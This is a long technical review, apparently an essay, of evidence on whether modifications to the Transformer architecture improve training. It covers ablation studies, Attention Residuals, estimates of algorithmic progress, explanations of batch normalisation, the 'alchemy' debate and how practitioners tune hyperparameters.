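| Mixture of softmaxes (combines several predictions of the next token) | 232 million | 2.24 | 1.821 | 76.8 | 26.8 |
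| Transparent attention (extra connections between layers) | 223 million | 3.33 | 1.874 | 54.3 | 26.8 |
| Fixup | 223 million | 2.95 | 2.067 | 58.6 | 26.3 |
| Dynamic convolution (replaces attention) | 257 million | 2.65 | 2.047 | 58.3 | 17.0 |

Most of the changes that helped were small, such as a new activation function or type of normalisation, or came with more weights or slower training. Several had been developed in the codebase that Narang and colleagues used, which may mean that a design works best in the code it was built for. The evidence for this is limited because some of those designs, including the Switch Transformer, also had far more weights than the baseline.

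Some changes worked in one application and failed in another. Transparent attention matched the baseline in translation but scored 17 points lower on SuperGLUE. Fixup, which had matched layer normalisation in its inventors' translation tests, was again close to the baseline in translation but far behind it on SuperGLUE.

Mistakes in the code could also have produced failures. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new versions. Six replied, and all confirmed that the code was correct.

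Another possible cause is that almost all the versions shared one set of hyperparameters. Narang and colleagues argued against this explanation because some designs should then have happened to suit those settings, but few did well. Their argument is weak because the settings came from an existing recipe for an ordinary Transformer, which gave the baseline an advantage.

Their experiment with the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly, is better evidence. After 65,536 steps, its loss was 2.40, compared with 2.18 for the baseline. They tried 25 other configurations, and the best reached 2.265 by cutting the number of repetitions from 16 to 2 and making the model slightly larger, which removed much of what made the design distinctive. None of the 25 matched the baseline, and 23 failed to improve on the untuned Universal Transformer. Zhao and colleagues mistakenly give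 23 as the number that did worse than the baseline.

### Nineteen newer changes

Zhao and colleagues trained a LLaMA-style baseline with 1.2 billion weights and 19 modified versions of it on the same 23 billion tokens with AdamW, and compared their average scores on twelve tasks. They then trained some of the versions again with 3 billion weights. The baseline scored 48.3% at the smaller size and 49.9% at the larger. The table shows how far each version's score differs from the baseline's, in percentage points. A dash means that they did not train that version at the larger size.

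| Change, as they built it | 1.2 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Softpick: subtracts a small amount from each attention proportion and sets negative results to zero | +0.93 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm: pre-norm for attention, post-norm for the feed-forward layer | +0.67 | diverged |
| QK-Norm: normalises queries and keys | +0.53 | +1.39 |
| Sandwich Norm: normalises before and after each part | +0.51 | +0.99 |
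| Squared ReLU instead of SwiGLU | +0.49 | +0.93 |
| Selective attention: some heads lower the scores other heads give to tokens | +0.45 | +1.07 |
| QK-Norm and GeGLU | +0.34 | +1.69 |
| QK-Norm and a gate on the output of attention | +0.26 | – |
| Softmax-Cap: limits extreme attention scores | +0.25 | – |
| Selective attention and QK-Norm | +0.23 | +1.18 |
| Value-Residual: mixes in the first layer's values | +0.17 | – |
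| GeGLU instead of SwiGLU | +0.05 | – |
| DenseFormer: adds up earlier layers' outputs with learned weights | −0.20 | – |
| Differential attention: subtracts one set of proportions from another | −0.50 | – |
| LayerScale: multiplies each part's output by learned numbers that start near zero | −0.91 | – |
| Hyper-connections (partial version) | −2.03 | diverged |
| Attention Residuals | −6.11 | −6.67 |
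| SSMax: multiplies attention scores by a learned factor that grows with the length of the text | −6.21 | diverged |
| Sigmoid attention: scores each token independently | −16.12 | −18.03 |

Six changes raised the score and six lowered it by more than twice the baseline's standard deviation, which was 0.21 points. After Zhao and colleagues corrected for 19 tests, only two improvements remained significant, Softpick and HybridNorm. Softpick also passed the test at 3 billion weights, but HybridNorm diverged with all three seeds they tried, between steps 2,800 and 3,500. They attribute the divergence to HybridNorm's post-norm feed-forward layers.

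Several of the other small gains are probably real, although single runs cannot establish which. All seven promising changes that finished training at the larger size beat the baseline there, by 1.17 points on average, compared with 0.50 at the smaller size. They were all compared with one baseline run, so an unusually low score on that run would have made all seven look better. But to explain the whole increase from 0.50 to 1.17, that score would have had to be about 0.7 points too low, which is more than three standard deviations as measured on the smaller model. QK-Norm, Sandwich Norm and squared ReLU also passed a less strict correction, which limits the share of false positives among the accepted results.

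The ranking of the promising changes varied much more than the direction of their effects. QK-Norm with GeGLU rose from seventh place to first, and Softpick fell from first to sixth. The result for squared ReLU also conflicts with the comparison in nGPT, where SwiGLU had the lower loss at all six sizes, although this comparison used task scores instead of loss.

### Weak points in the 2026 comparison

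Softpick's improvement is fairly secure because Zhao and colleagues trained it with three seeds, and each run beat every baseline run. But they trained HybridNorm only once at the smaller size. Their test treats the standard deviation as exactly known, although three runs give only a rough estimate. A t-test that pools the nine repeated runs of the baseline, QK-Norm and Softpick gives HybridNorm a p-value of about 0.013, five times the corrected significance threshold of 0.0026.

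Sigmoid attention scored far below the baseline despite its similar loss, perhaps partly because Zhao and colleagues divided every attention weight by the length of the text. With 1,024 tokens, no token could receive a weight above about 0.1%, whereas ordinary attention can give nearly all the weight to one token. To pass on a single word's value at full strength, the sigmoid version would need weights elsewhere in the network to be about a thousand times larger. This would explain why accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests guessing the last word of a passage, fell from 42% to almost zero. A version that let individual attention weights grow towards one might not have failed this way.

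The reported scores for sigmoid attention are also inconsistent. Zhao and colleagues write that scores fell by 3 to 8 points on each of the eleven tasks other than the one with the 42-point drop. Even if all eleven fell by 8, the average would fall by (42 + 11 × 8) / 12 = 10.8 points, not the reported 16.1. They also write that SSMax scores fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points on nearly every task, yet report an average fall of 6.2. Either the averages or the descriptions must be wrong. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, though a fall of 10.8 points with almost no change in loss would still be striking.

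Zhao and colleagues did not properly test hyper-connections. The full design keeps several running vectors, or streams, for each token. Learned weights combine the streams into one input before attention or the feed-forward layer. Other weights then distribute the output among the streams, and a small matrix mixes the streams with one another. Zhao and colleagues instead kept one ordinary running vector and added a slow-moving average of past outputs. They left out the mixing because their code did not give access to the inputs that mixing needs.

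They suggest that hyper-connections may help only in much larger models, and give DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, as an example of a model that uses them. But *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) cites DeepSeek-V3 as an example of a model with standard residual connections. The Kimi Team, at Moonshot AI, also tested mHC, a version of hyper-connections that constrains the mixing matrix to keep training stable. It lowered the loss by 0.019–0.026 in models of five sizes, from 194 to 528 million weights used per token. Tencent's own Hy4 model has four parallel streams.

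### Attention Residuals

The sharpest disagreement concerns Attention Residuals, the Kimi Team's own design. In an ordinary pre-norm Transformer, the input to each attention or feed-forward part is the sum of the token's embedding and all earlier outputs, each counted once. As the sum grows, each output becomes a smaller share of it, so later parts have to produce larger outputs to have any influence. Attention Residuals replace the sum with a weighted average:

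h = α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + αₖvₖ,

where v₀ is the embedding and the other v's are the earlier outputs. Each part of the network has a learned query w. It gives source i the score w · RMSNorm(vᵢ), and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. If three sources score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. The query is the same for every token, but the weights differ because the outputs do. Raschka, in an explainer also called *Attention Residuals*, contrasts this with mHC, which mixes several streams at one depth instead of choosing among outputs from different depths.

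Storing every earlier output takes a lot of memory in large models, so the block version adds up outputs as usual within each of about eight blocks and applies the weighted average to the block totals.

Four groups have compared the design with ordinary residual connections:

| Group | Models | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Team | Mixture of experts, 194–528 million weights in use per token | 0.020–0.026 lower (block version) |
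| Su | Ordinary feed-forward layers, 0.5 billion weights | 0.024 lower |
| Yandex | 5–15 billion weights | About 0.017 lower (block version) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Ordinary feed-forward layers, 1.2 billion weights | 0.33 higher |

The Kimi Team used hyperparameters chosen for the baseline, which should have favoured it. They fitted a curve to each design's results, and at the largest amount of compute the fitted loss was 1.714 for the baseline and 1.692 for the block version. The baseline's loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.057, so it would need (1.714 / 1.692)^(1/0.057), or about 1.25 times as much compute, to match the block version's loss. The block version adds less than 4% to training time.

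They then trained a model with 48 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens, once with each kind of residual connection. The version with Attention Residuals scored higher on 14 of 15 benchmarks and tied on the other. Its largest gain, from 36.9% to 44.4%, was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. That test has only 198 questions, so the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The consistent results across benchmarks are therefore better evidence for Attention Residuals than that one gain.

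In *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, Su (2026) trained the design with three seeds and got an average loss of 2.973, with a standard deviation of 0.001, compared with 2.997 for ordinary residual connections. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, Yandex's Alice AI Team (2026) also reported gains of about 3 points on MMLU-Pro and 4.9 points on a school mathematics test, and adopted the design for an 80-billion-weight model. The task scores matter here because Yandex found that loss on held-out training text poorly predicted how models ranked on benchmarks.

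Zhao and colleagues suggest that the design may need a larger model or a mixture of experts. Su's result counts against both explanations, because it came from a model with no experts, fewer than half as many weights as theirs, and less than half as much training data.

The starting values also differed. The Kimi Team write that the queries "must be initialized to zero", which gives every source the same weight. The average is then the ordinary sum divided by the number of sources, and the normalisation that follows removes the effect of that division. The network therefore initially computes the same function as an ordinary pre-norm Transformer, and moves away from it only as training changes the queries.

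The random starting values that Zhao and colleagues gave the queries are unlikely to explain why their network's loss was 13% higher than the baseline's. The values had a standard deviation of 0.02, and the formula divides each score by about 45, the square root of the vector's length. The starting scores are therefore only about 0.02 in size, and the weights are within a few percent of equal. The division also makes the weights about 45 times less sensitive to changes in the query. This could delay any benefit, but it shouldn't raise the loss, because a network whose queries barely change should perform about as well as the baseline.

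The cause is therefore probably something else. The Kimi Team treat attention outputs and feed-forward outputs as separate sources and compute a new average before each part. Zhao and colleagues describe averaging the outputs of whole layers and replacing only the residual connection after attention. They also used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0003, while Su and the Kimi Team's largest run used Muon. A programming mistake is also possible. Zhao and colleagues say they checked their version against the original line by line, but their formula has a scaling factor that the original lacks. Training both versions in the same code, with each optimiser, would distinguish between these explanations.

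Three groups found an improvement of about 0.02, so their results are a better guide to the design than one large failure of a modified version. Details can still matter as much as the main idea. The Kimi Team tested DenseFormer, whose learned weights are the same for every token, and got a loss of 1.767, no better than the baseline's 1.766. Zhao and colleagues also found no benefit from DenseFormer. But when the Kimi Team replaced the queries in their own design with weights that were the same for every token, the loss was 1.749. The two designs are similar in principle, but their losses differ by 0.018, which is almost as large as the block version's advantage.

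Su also found that the scores could be computed from part of the vector. Using only the last 128 of its 1,024 numbers lowered the loss from 2.973 to 2.944, a larger improvement than switching from ordinary residual connections to the original design had given. Using a quarter of the vector also helped in single runs of models with 1 and 4 billion weights.

The best network shape also depends on the type of residual connection. The Kimi Team compared Attention Residuals with ordinary residual connections in 25 combinations of depth, width and number of attention heads, using equal compute. Attention Residuals had lower loss in all 25, by 0.019–0.063, and did best in a deeper, narrower network than the baseline did. Comparing the two in a shape chosen for ordinary residual connections may therefore understate the benefit of Attention Residuals.

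### How much architecture has contributed

A 1.25-fold saving is tiny compared with some estimates of past progress. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had reduced the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Whitfill argues that the true figure may be about ten times lower.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated where gains in training efficiency came from. They removed or replaced one component of a small Transformer at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Changing the activation function or the positional encoding made little difference, and changing the learning-rate schedule made almost none. Normalisation and the optimiser mattered more, but each reduced the compute needed by less than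 a factor of two.

The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for switching from LSTMs to Transformers, predicted that a modern Transformer would need 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM. When Gundlach and colleagues measured the combined effect directly, the reduction was 7.9 times. Combining the gains reported in separate papers can therefore greatly exaggerate the total.

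The figure of 7.9 applies only at a loss of 5.3, which is high enough to reach with little compute. At a loss of 4.4, the Transformer's advantage was 29 times, because its loss fell faster as compute increased. Gundlach and colleagues then undid four later improvements to the Transformer: its activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. The older version needed more compute, but its loss fell at almost the same rate. Those improvements therefore seem to reduce the compute needed by about the same proportion at any scale, while the reduction from replacing LSTMs grows with scale.

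Extending these curves to the compute of leading models in 2023 gives a total saving of about 3,360 times:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with early Transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted, including mixture of experts | 2.6 |

The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which allows multiplied factors to be added. The estimate for the balance between size and data assumes that developers followed the published advice of the time, but Gundlach and colleagues could not confirm this for many models.

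The extrapolation is very long. Their Transformers had at most 29 million weights. Training one of that size on the Chinchilla amount of data takes about 10¹⁷ operations, and the 2023 figure is about 100,000 times larger. A small error in the estimate of how fast the LSTM's loss falls would therefore change the factor of 352 considerably. They also note that few researchers have studied how to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. This is a serious possibility, because in 2017 Melis and colleagues moved an LSTM from last place to first by tuning it carefully.

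If the pattern holds, the apparent pace of progress depends on the model chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage of mixture-of-experts Transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year as developers use more compute, while the advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about two times.

In 2022, Tay and colleagues compared ten kinds of architecture at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion weights and found that the best one changed with size. Small experiments can therefore reject designs that would help large models. Since researchers try most new ideas on small models, they may already have discarded some of these designs.

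## Explanations of why a design works

If researchers knew why a design worked, they could predict whether it would help a larger model and would depend less on small experiments. Measuring a design's benefit does not explain it. Shazeer's tests showed that gated units lower the loss, but Shazeer had no explanation for the gain, so no one could predict from the tests alone which untried gates would also work.

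An explanation is easy to invent once the result is known. A stricter test is whether it correctly predicts the effect of an untried change, preferably one for which a rival explanation predicts a different effect. Researchers have tested explanations of batch normalisation this way.

### Adding the shift back

Ioffe and Szegedy, who introduced batch normalisation in 2015, thought it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift". Each layer learns from the outputs of the previous layer, which training changes at every step. If a unit has trained on inputs that average 0 and an update moves the average to 0.5, the unit has to adjust. Batch normalisation should prevent this by keeping the mean and variance of the inputs steady.

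Ioffe and Szegedy showed that networks trained faster with batch normalisation, but this did not establish that steadier inputs were the reason. That explanation became popular, but *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, calls it an under-specified intuition.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested whether batch normalisation helps by keeping each layer's inputs steady. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, with it, and with it followed by random noise. The noise had a non-zero mean, and its distribution changed at every step, so each layer's inputs kept shifting. If steady inputs explained the benefit, the noise should have removed it. But the noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation. It also trained much better than the network without batch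 normalisation, even though its layers' inputs were less stable.

The same noise completely prevented the network without batch normalisation from training, so shifting inputs can do harm. Batch normalisation may help a network tolerate them. Suppose the noise moves a unit's values from −1, 0 and 1 to −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. If the next layer doubles them and normalises the results, it gets −1.22, 0 and 1.22 in both cases. (This ignores the activation function, which would let some of the shift through.)

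A second experiment counts against this version. Santurkar and colleagues calculated each layer's gradient before and after updating the layers below it. If batch normalisation protected a layer from changes below, the two gradients should have been more alike with it, but they were often less alike. In a 25-layer network without activation functions, updating the lower layers hardly changed the gradients when batch normalisation was absent. With batch normalisation, the gradients before and after the update were almost unrelated, yet the network trained far better. Faster learning could explain some of this difference, since a network that changes more per step also disturbs its upper layers more.

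### A smoother loss

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother, meaning that the gradient changes less as the weights move. A case with one weight shows why this would help. If the loss is ½aw², where a is the curvature, the gradient is aw, and each step of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηa, where η is the learning rate. At η = 0.1 and a = 19, each step multiplies w by −0.9, so w shrinks towards the minimum at zero. If a is 21, each step multiplies w by −1.1, and training diverges. Training converges only if η is below 2/a, so lower curvature allows a higher learning rate.

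They measured smoothness by moving the weights various distances along the gradient and recording how much the gradient changed. Early in training, it changed almost a hundred times less with batch normalisation. They also proved a bound for one unit's outputs over a batch of m examples. If g is the gradient for those outputs without batch normalisation, the squared length of the gradient with it is at most

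(γ²/σ²) × (‖g‖² − (sum of g)²/m − (g · ŷ)²/m),

where ŷ contains the normalised outputs, σ is their standard deviation before normalisation, and γ is the learned scale. The two subtractions remove the parts of the gradient that would shift or stretch all the outputs together, because normalisation cancels such changes. For g = (3, 1, 1, −1) and ŷ = (1, 1, −1, −1), the bracket is 12 − 4 − 4 = 4. If γ equals σ, the squared length therefore falls from 12 to at most 4.

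But if γ is twice σ, the bound is 16, and the gradient could be larger than before. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) says that batch normalisation has this smoothing effect in certain situations, such as when γ is smaller than σ. Santurkar and colleagues argue that σ tends to be large in practice. Their proof covers one added layer at a single moment in training, so it does not show that the whole network will train faster.

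Better evidence comes from an experiment for which the two explanations lead to opposite predictions. Santurkar and colleagues replaced the standard deviation in batch normalisation with other measures of size, such as one based on the largest value. The inputs to each layer then shifted more than in a network without normalisation, but the loss was about as smooth as with batch normalisation. The networks also trained about as well, as the smoothness explanation predicts.

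But in all these experiments, smoothness changed together with normalisation. Separating their effects would require an experiment that changes one without the other. Santurkar and colleagues also left out networks with residual connections, which most large networks now have, because these connections seem to have some of the same benefits and would have confounded the results.

*Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggests that part of the benefit of batch normalisation comes from separating the length of a unit's weights from their direction. The weights (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction, so they give the same output after normalisation, and a learned parameter, γ, sets the size of that output separately. Weight normalisation, which makes the same separation without normalising the layer's values, has also sped up training.

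According to an explanation described in the thesis *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020), batch normalisation smooths the loss of residual networks by giving most blocks little influence at the start of training, so that the network at first behaves like a shallow one. If so, initialising the blocks near zero should replace much of what batch normalisation does. Fixup initialises them this way and can train very deep networks, but with a higher error on ImageNet than batch normalisation gives. The explanation therefore accounts better for why deep networks become trainable than for their final accuracy.

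The edge of stability, a regularity described by Simon and colleagues, makes the smoothness explanation harder to interpret. When gradient descent uses all the data at every step, the largest curvature typically rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays there. At a learning rate of 0.1, it would settle near 20, the limit in the one-weight example. Curvature therefore depends on the learning rate as well as the design, so smoothness is not a fixed property that determines which learning rates will work.

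### The alchemy dispute

Batch normalisation also featured in a public argument about standards of explanation. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht received an award for an older paper at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy because researchers relied on methods that worked well but that they barely understood.

In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht said they mainly wanted better experiments, not more mathematics. They asked researchers to run controlled experiments, as physicists do, instead of trying things until something beat a benchmark. They called "because it worked" a "justification of last resort". They also said that they admired batch normalisation and that Rahimi had accidentally left out the sentence saying so.

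Success in practice can mislead people about why a design works. One proposed reason is that practitioners adjust an architecture until gradient descent or Adam can train it, so the architectures that survive are those that suit these optimisers. An optimiser that reduces the training error faster can then do worse on new data. People have selected networks for which gradient descent finds good solutions, which may make it look as though gradient descent has a special ability to find them.

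Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, objected to Rahimi's criticism in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that engineering has almost always come before theory. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He added that theorists rarely study a complicated phenomenon until it has practical importance. He also thought the criticism was dangerous, because researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite good results, when theory could not guarantee that training would converge. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when they were lost somewhere else.

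This is a good argument against rejecting useful methods, but Rahimi and Recht had not proposed rejecting them. A laboratory can use batch normalisation while investigating why it works. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemy was useful and described the problem as one of teaching. Experts develop intuitions by running many experiments, but newcomers hear about entire models rather than small building blocks they could learn to reason about. The blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* defended theorists who start with simple cases, on the grounds that searching where the light is best makes sense for someone who wants to understand the terrain and not just find the keys.

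LeCun doubted that simple theorems specific to neural networks would ever exist. He compared the networks with fluid flow and the motion of three bodies, for which there are no general formulas (quoted in Synced, 2017). But Simon and colleagues use fluid flow to make nearly the opposite point, that theories of neural networks could be useful in the way the Reynolds number is. Engineers calculate this number from a pipe's diameter and the fluid's speed, density and viscosity, and use it to predict whether the flow will be turbulent without solving the full equations. Water moving at 1 metre per second through a 2-centimetre pipe has a Reynolds number of about 20,000, and the flow is turbulent. At 5 centimetres per second the number is about 1,000, and the flow is smooth.

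Rahimi and several colleagues later proposed practical habits, such as removing the parts of a new algorithm one at a time and running basic sanity tests, according to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*. Removing a part can show that it matters, but finding out why usually takes a different experiment. Santurkar and colleagues learned more about why batch normalisation works by adding noise after it than they could have by removing it.

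### The comparison with optics

In a later essay, *Would you say deep learning is mature enough to be taught*, Rahimi used lens design to show what a good explanation would look like. Lens designers, like network designers, start with a known stack of components, simulate it, add parts to correct its faults, and let a computer adjust the numbers. But each of the 36 elements in the essay's example lens is there to correct a particular distortion, and the designer knows what it does to the light. Network designers have no common language for what each layer does.

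Optics has several levels of description. Ray optics treats light as straight lines, wave optics covers more effects, and Maxwell's equations cover more still. Each simpler level follows from the more detailed one below it under certain assumptions, so a designer can use the simplest level that is sufficient for the question. Ray optics gives the formula 1/f = 1/u + 1/v for a thin lens, where f is the focal length and u and v are the distances from the lens to the object and the image. A 50-millimetre lens therefore focuses an object 2 metres away at 51.3 millimetres behind the lens.

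The essay also qualifies LeCun's historical argument. Trial and error was enough to invent the telescope, but improving it took theory. Galileo built a telescope that magnified ten times long before Newton formalised ray optics, but he did not understand light well enough to correct the coloured fringes or widen the view. The early theories could be wrong about the nature of light and still help engineers. Huygens and Maxwell assumed that light travelled through a substance called the ether, but their models still gave useful predictions.

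Rahimi tried to match six observations about training with published explanations, and found that researchers disagreed even about some of the observations. One disputed observation was that networks do better on new data if they end up in a flat region of the loss. Some researchers thought this was true, some had evidence against it, and Rahimi thought it was logically impossible. The explanations also did not fit together into levels, as explanations in optics do.

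### The 2026 case for a theory

Simon and colleagues argued in April 2026, citing five bodies of evidence, that a predictive theory is emerging. They call it "learning mechanics", by analogy with the branches of physics, and want it to predict overall features of training rather than the path of every weight.

One kind of explanation uses simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly. A deep network without activation functions, given suitable starting weights and data, learns the strongest patterns first, and ordinary networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones. Another simplification assumes that the network's output depends linearly on changes to its weights. The resulting theory accurately predicts error on new data, but only for networks trained so that this assumption approximately holds. It often overestimates how much data ordinary networks need, because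 it leaves out how their internal features change during training.

Theorists also study the limit of infinite width, where the result of training depends on how one scales the network's output. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. When they multiplied its output by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with the three units of the target network. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss still fell but the weights barely moved. Analysing these cases led to µP, the rules for carrying a learning rate over to a wider network. The theory is less settled for depth. In Transformers, dividing each block's contribution by the number of blocks leads to a different solution from dividing it by the square root of that number, and it is unclear which case matters more.

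The third body of evidence is a set of simple laws found by experiment, such as the edge of stability and scaling laws. Developers use scaling laws to decide how to divide their compute between a larger model and more data. But nobody can reliably use the properties of the data and the architecture to calculate how fast the loss will fall as the model and dataset grow, so developers have to fit the curve to training runs.

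Work on hyperparameters has produced the most practical advice, including µP and rules for changing the batch size. With plain gradient descent, doubling the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps will often leave training on nearly the same path. For adaptive optimisers such as Adam, the theoretical rule is to multiply the learning rate by √2 when the batch size doubles. These rules do not determine the best batch size, which depends on how much extra computation someone will accept to finish sooner.

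Simon and colleagues also cite similarities between networks of different designs. Convolutional networks and Transformers classify images about equally well when trained with the same compute, data and recipe. Some image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. If very different designs learn almost the same function, it is less surprising that so many changes to the Transformer make little difference. But designs that have similar abilities after training can still need very different amounts of compute.

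### What sceptics answer

*Quick paper review*, a critical response to Simon and colleagues, argues that the theory has mostly explained results people already knew. It accepts µP as an exception, but says people could also have found such rules by experiment or from a toy model. The reviewer adds that engineers who train language models have not found the academic theory useful. Simon and colleagues concede that theory has little influence on everyday practice. They reply that theories of small parts of the process can be useful long before anyone can explain a whole language model, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop.

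Earlier failures are another reason for scepticism. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* recounts how researchers tried to explain why networks do well on new data by showing that they were simple in some mathematical sense. In 2016, a team led by Zhang trained standard networks on images with random labels. One network learned 95.2% of the random labels in ImageNet's training set. The same type of network, trained the same way, could therefore generalise or memorise depending on the data, so no measure of simplicity that ignored the data could explain the difference. The essay's writer found learning mechanics too unambitious to be interesting, but became slightly more positive after reading more of the work on very wide networks.

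Some theorists are also modest about their progress. *A Quickstart Guide to Learning Mechanics* (2025) describes the field's successes as "notable but few" and its progress as a set of separate islands. It starts with the topics that researchers understand best, which are the size of the values inside a network and the choice of hyperparameters. It then covers the stability of training, followed by what networks learn and why they generalise.

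The evidence on particular design choices follows a similar pattern:

| Design choice | What theory predicts | How far the prediction has held |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the starting weights | How fast the signal shrinks or grows with depth | Well in plain networks; the scale matters less with normalisation and residual connections |
| Learning rate for a wider network | How to change it with width | Often well, with failures in some architectures and doubts about long runs |
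| Learning rate for a larger batch | How to change it with batch size | Often approximately |
| Pre-norm or post-norm | Post-norm needs a warm-up because its early gradients are large | Post-norm did need one, but later work questions the reason |
| Gated activation functions | Slower at first, then faster than ungated ones | Held in small experiments |
| Batch normalisation | Other methods that smooth the loss should also help | Held for related forms of normalisation |
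| Muon | Equalising the singular values gives the best step under one measure of size | Random singular values worked about as well |

Only the predictions about starting weights and learning rates give numbers a designer can use before training, and the learning-rate rules still need a tuned value to start from. The explanations of gating and batch normalisation have passed some tests, but they do not predict how much either will improve a new network. Simon and colleagues list normalisation, residual connections, attention and gating among the innovations that simple models have yet to explain. They also say it is still unclear why Adam and Muon train language models better than plain gradient descent.

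A doubtful explanation can still lead to a good design. Ioffe and Szegedy developed batch normalisation to reduce internal covariate shift, and it improved training, but probably not for that reason. A design's success is therefore weak evidence for the theory that inspired it.

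## How practitioners decide

Theory settles few design choices, so practitioners rely mainly on habit, other people's results and their own experiments. Research on practitioners has mostly covered how they tune hyperparameters, not how they choose an architecture.

### What practitioners report

Bouthillier and Varoquaux (2020), in *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, asked researchers with papers at two leading conferences how they ran their experiments. About 36% of the NeurIPS authors and 49% of the ICLR authors replied. According to Varoquaux's summary, the vast majority of the experimental papers involved some tuning, and almost half of the authors who tuned did so by hand. Most of the others used grid search, which tries every combination of a few values for each hyperparameter. They typically tuned three to five hyperparameters with fewer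 than 50 training runs. With five hyperparameters, that is enough for a grid of two values each, but not three. Most authors also tuned their baselines, though not necessarily as thoroughly as their own methods.

The survey is almost seven years old, but *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) describes manual tuning as still common and often unreported. Some people may tune without realising it. Someone who tries several ways of preparing the data and keeps the best one is choosing a hyperparameter, even if their paper never mentions the others. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) warns that someone who studies each result before choosing the next setting can overfit the validation data, and that the search is hard for others to reproduce.

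In *Practitioner Motives to Select Hyperparameter Optimization Methods*, Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues (2022) investigated why practitioners tune hyperparameters the way they do when better tools exist. Bayesian optimisation, for example, uses the results so far to predict which settings to try next, and usually needs fewer runs than grid search. They interviewed 20 practitioners and surveyed another 71, of whom 31 finished the questionnaire. More of the survey respondents had used manual tuning than any other method. Almost all (97%) wanted better performance, but 76% also wanted to save effort, 69% to understand their model better, and 58% to meet their audience's expectations.

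Two academics interviewed chose grid search because their readers knew it and they would have had to explain Bayesian optimisation in the paper. One scientist tuned by hand to avoid arguing with colleagues over shared computers. Another interviewee would have turned down even a "mega highly optimized" tool if it lacked a convenient online dashboard.

One sensible reason to tune by hand is that people who change one setting and watch the result may learn something they can use in their next project. Some practitioners tuned by hand because they believed they knew their model well enough to find good settings in fewer runs than a program. Hasebrook and colleagues knew of no solid evidence that people can do this, and cited several studies in which programs did better. Many people combine the two approaches. All 16 practitioners interviewed for *Whither AutoML?* (2021) used automatic tools alongside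 manual work, for instance by giving the tool hints or checking its output.

### How good their judgement is

Tuning by hand depends on judgement, which *ArchitectureIQ* tested. Ten machine learning researchers each answered 50 questions about which of three training recipes would give the best result. They averaged 51% correct, compared with 33% for guessing, so they had some useful intuition. The questions were easier than many real decisions in one respect, because the benchmark included only cases where the same recipe won with all ten seeds.

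The best researcher scored 66%, but part of that may be luck. If all ten researchers had a true accuracy of 51%, the highest score would still average about 62%. The benchmark's developers also stress that the best human scored 65% on questions about architecture alone, while the AI model GPT-6 Astra scored 38%. About a third of the benchmark's questions are of this type, so the human score probably comes from about 17 questions, with 11 answered correctly.

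Doing well on this test seems to depend largely on judging the learning rate. A simple rule built around an estimate of each recipe's effective learning rate got 78% of the questions right, slightly more than the best AI models. The networks were tiny and the data artificial, so the rule and the researchers' scores may not carry over to large models.

### What each reason is worth

People who cannot trust their intuition need other reasons for a choice, and some reasons are much stronger than others. The weakest is that a setting is the default. Defaults tend to be safe, because many people have used them and would have noticed frequent failures. But a default is seldom the best choice for a particular network, as Wen and colleagues found when they retuned a common AdamW recipe.

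Precedent is a somewhat stronger justification. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide by Hugging Face, a company that develops and hosts open models, gives several examples, including the first Qwen models, which started from Llama's architecture, and Kimi K2, which started from DeepSeek-V3's. A successful model proves that its whole recipe can work at that size, but not that every part helps, because the recipe can succeed despite a useless or slightly harmful component.

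Several precedents may also share a single origin. Hugging Face lists the settings of eight well-known models, and six of them raised the learning rate over exactly 2,000 warm-up steps. Their initial batch sizes ranged from 2.3 to 18.9 million tokens, so the warm-up covered from about 5 to 38 billion tokens. Separate searches are unlikely to have all arrived at the same round number. Four of the six models come from DeepSeek, and the other developers may have copied the figure from an earlier recipe.

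An ablation in the team's own code is better evidence about a single component, because it shows whether the design works in that code. Hugging Face, for example, tested whether several attention heads in its model SmolLM3 could share keys and values. *SmolLM3* reports that a version with 3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, performed as well with shared keys and values as with separate ones. The value of such a test depends on how closely it resembles the final run and whether the difference exceeds the variation between seeds.

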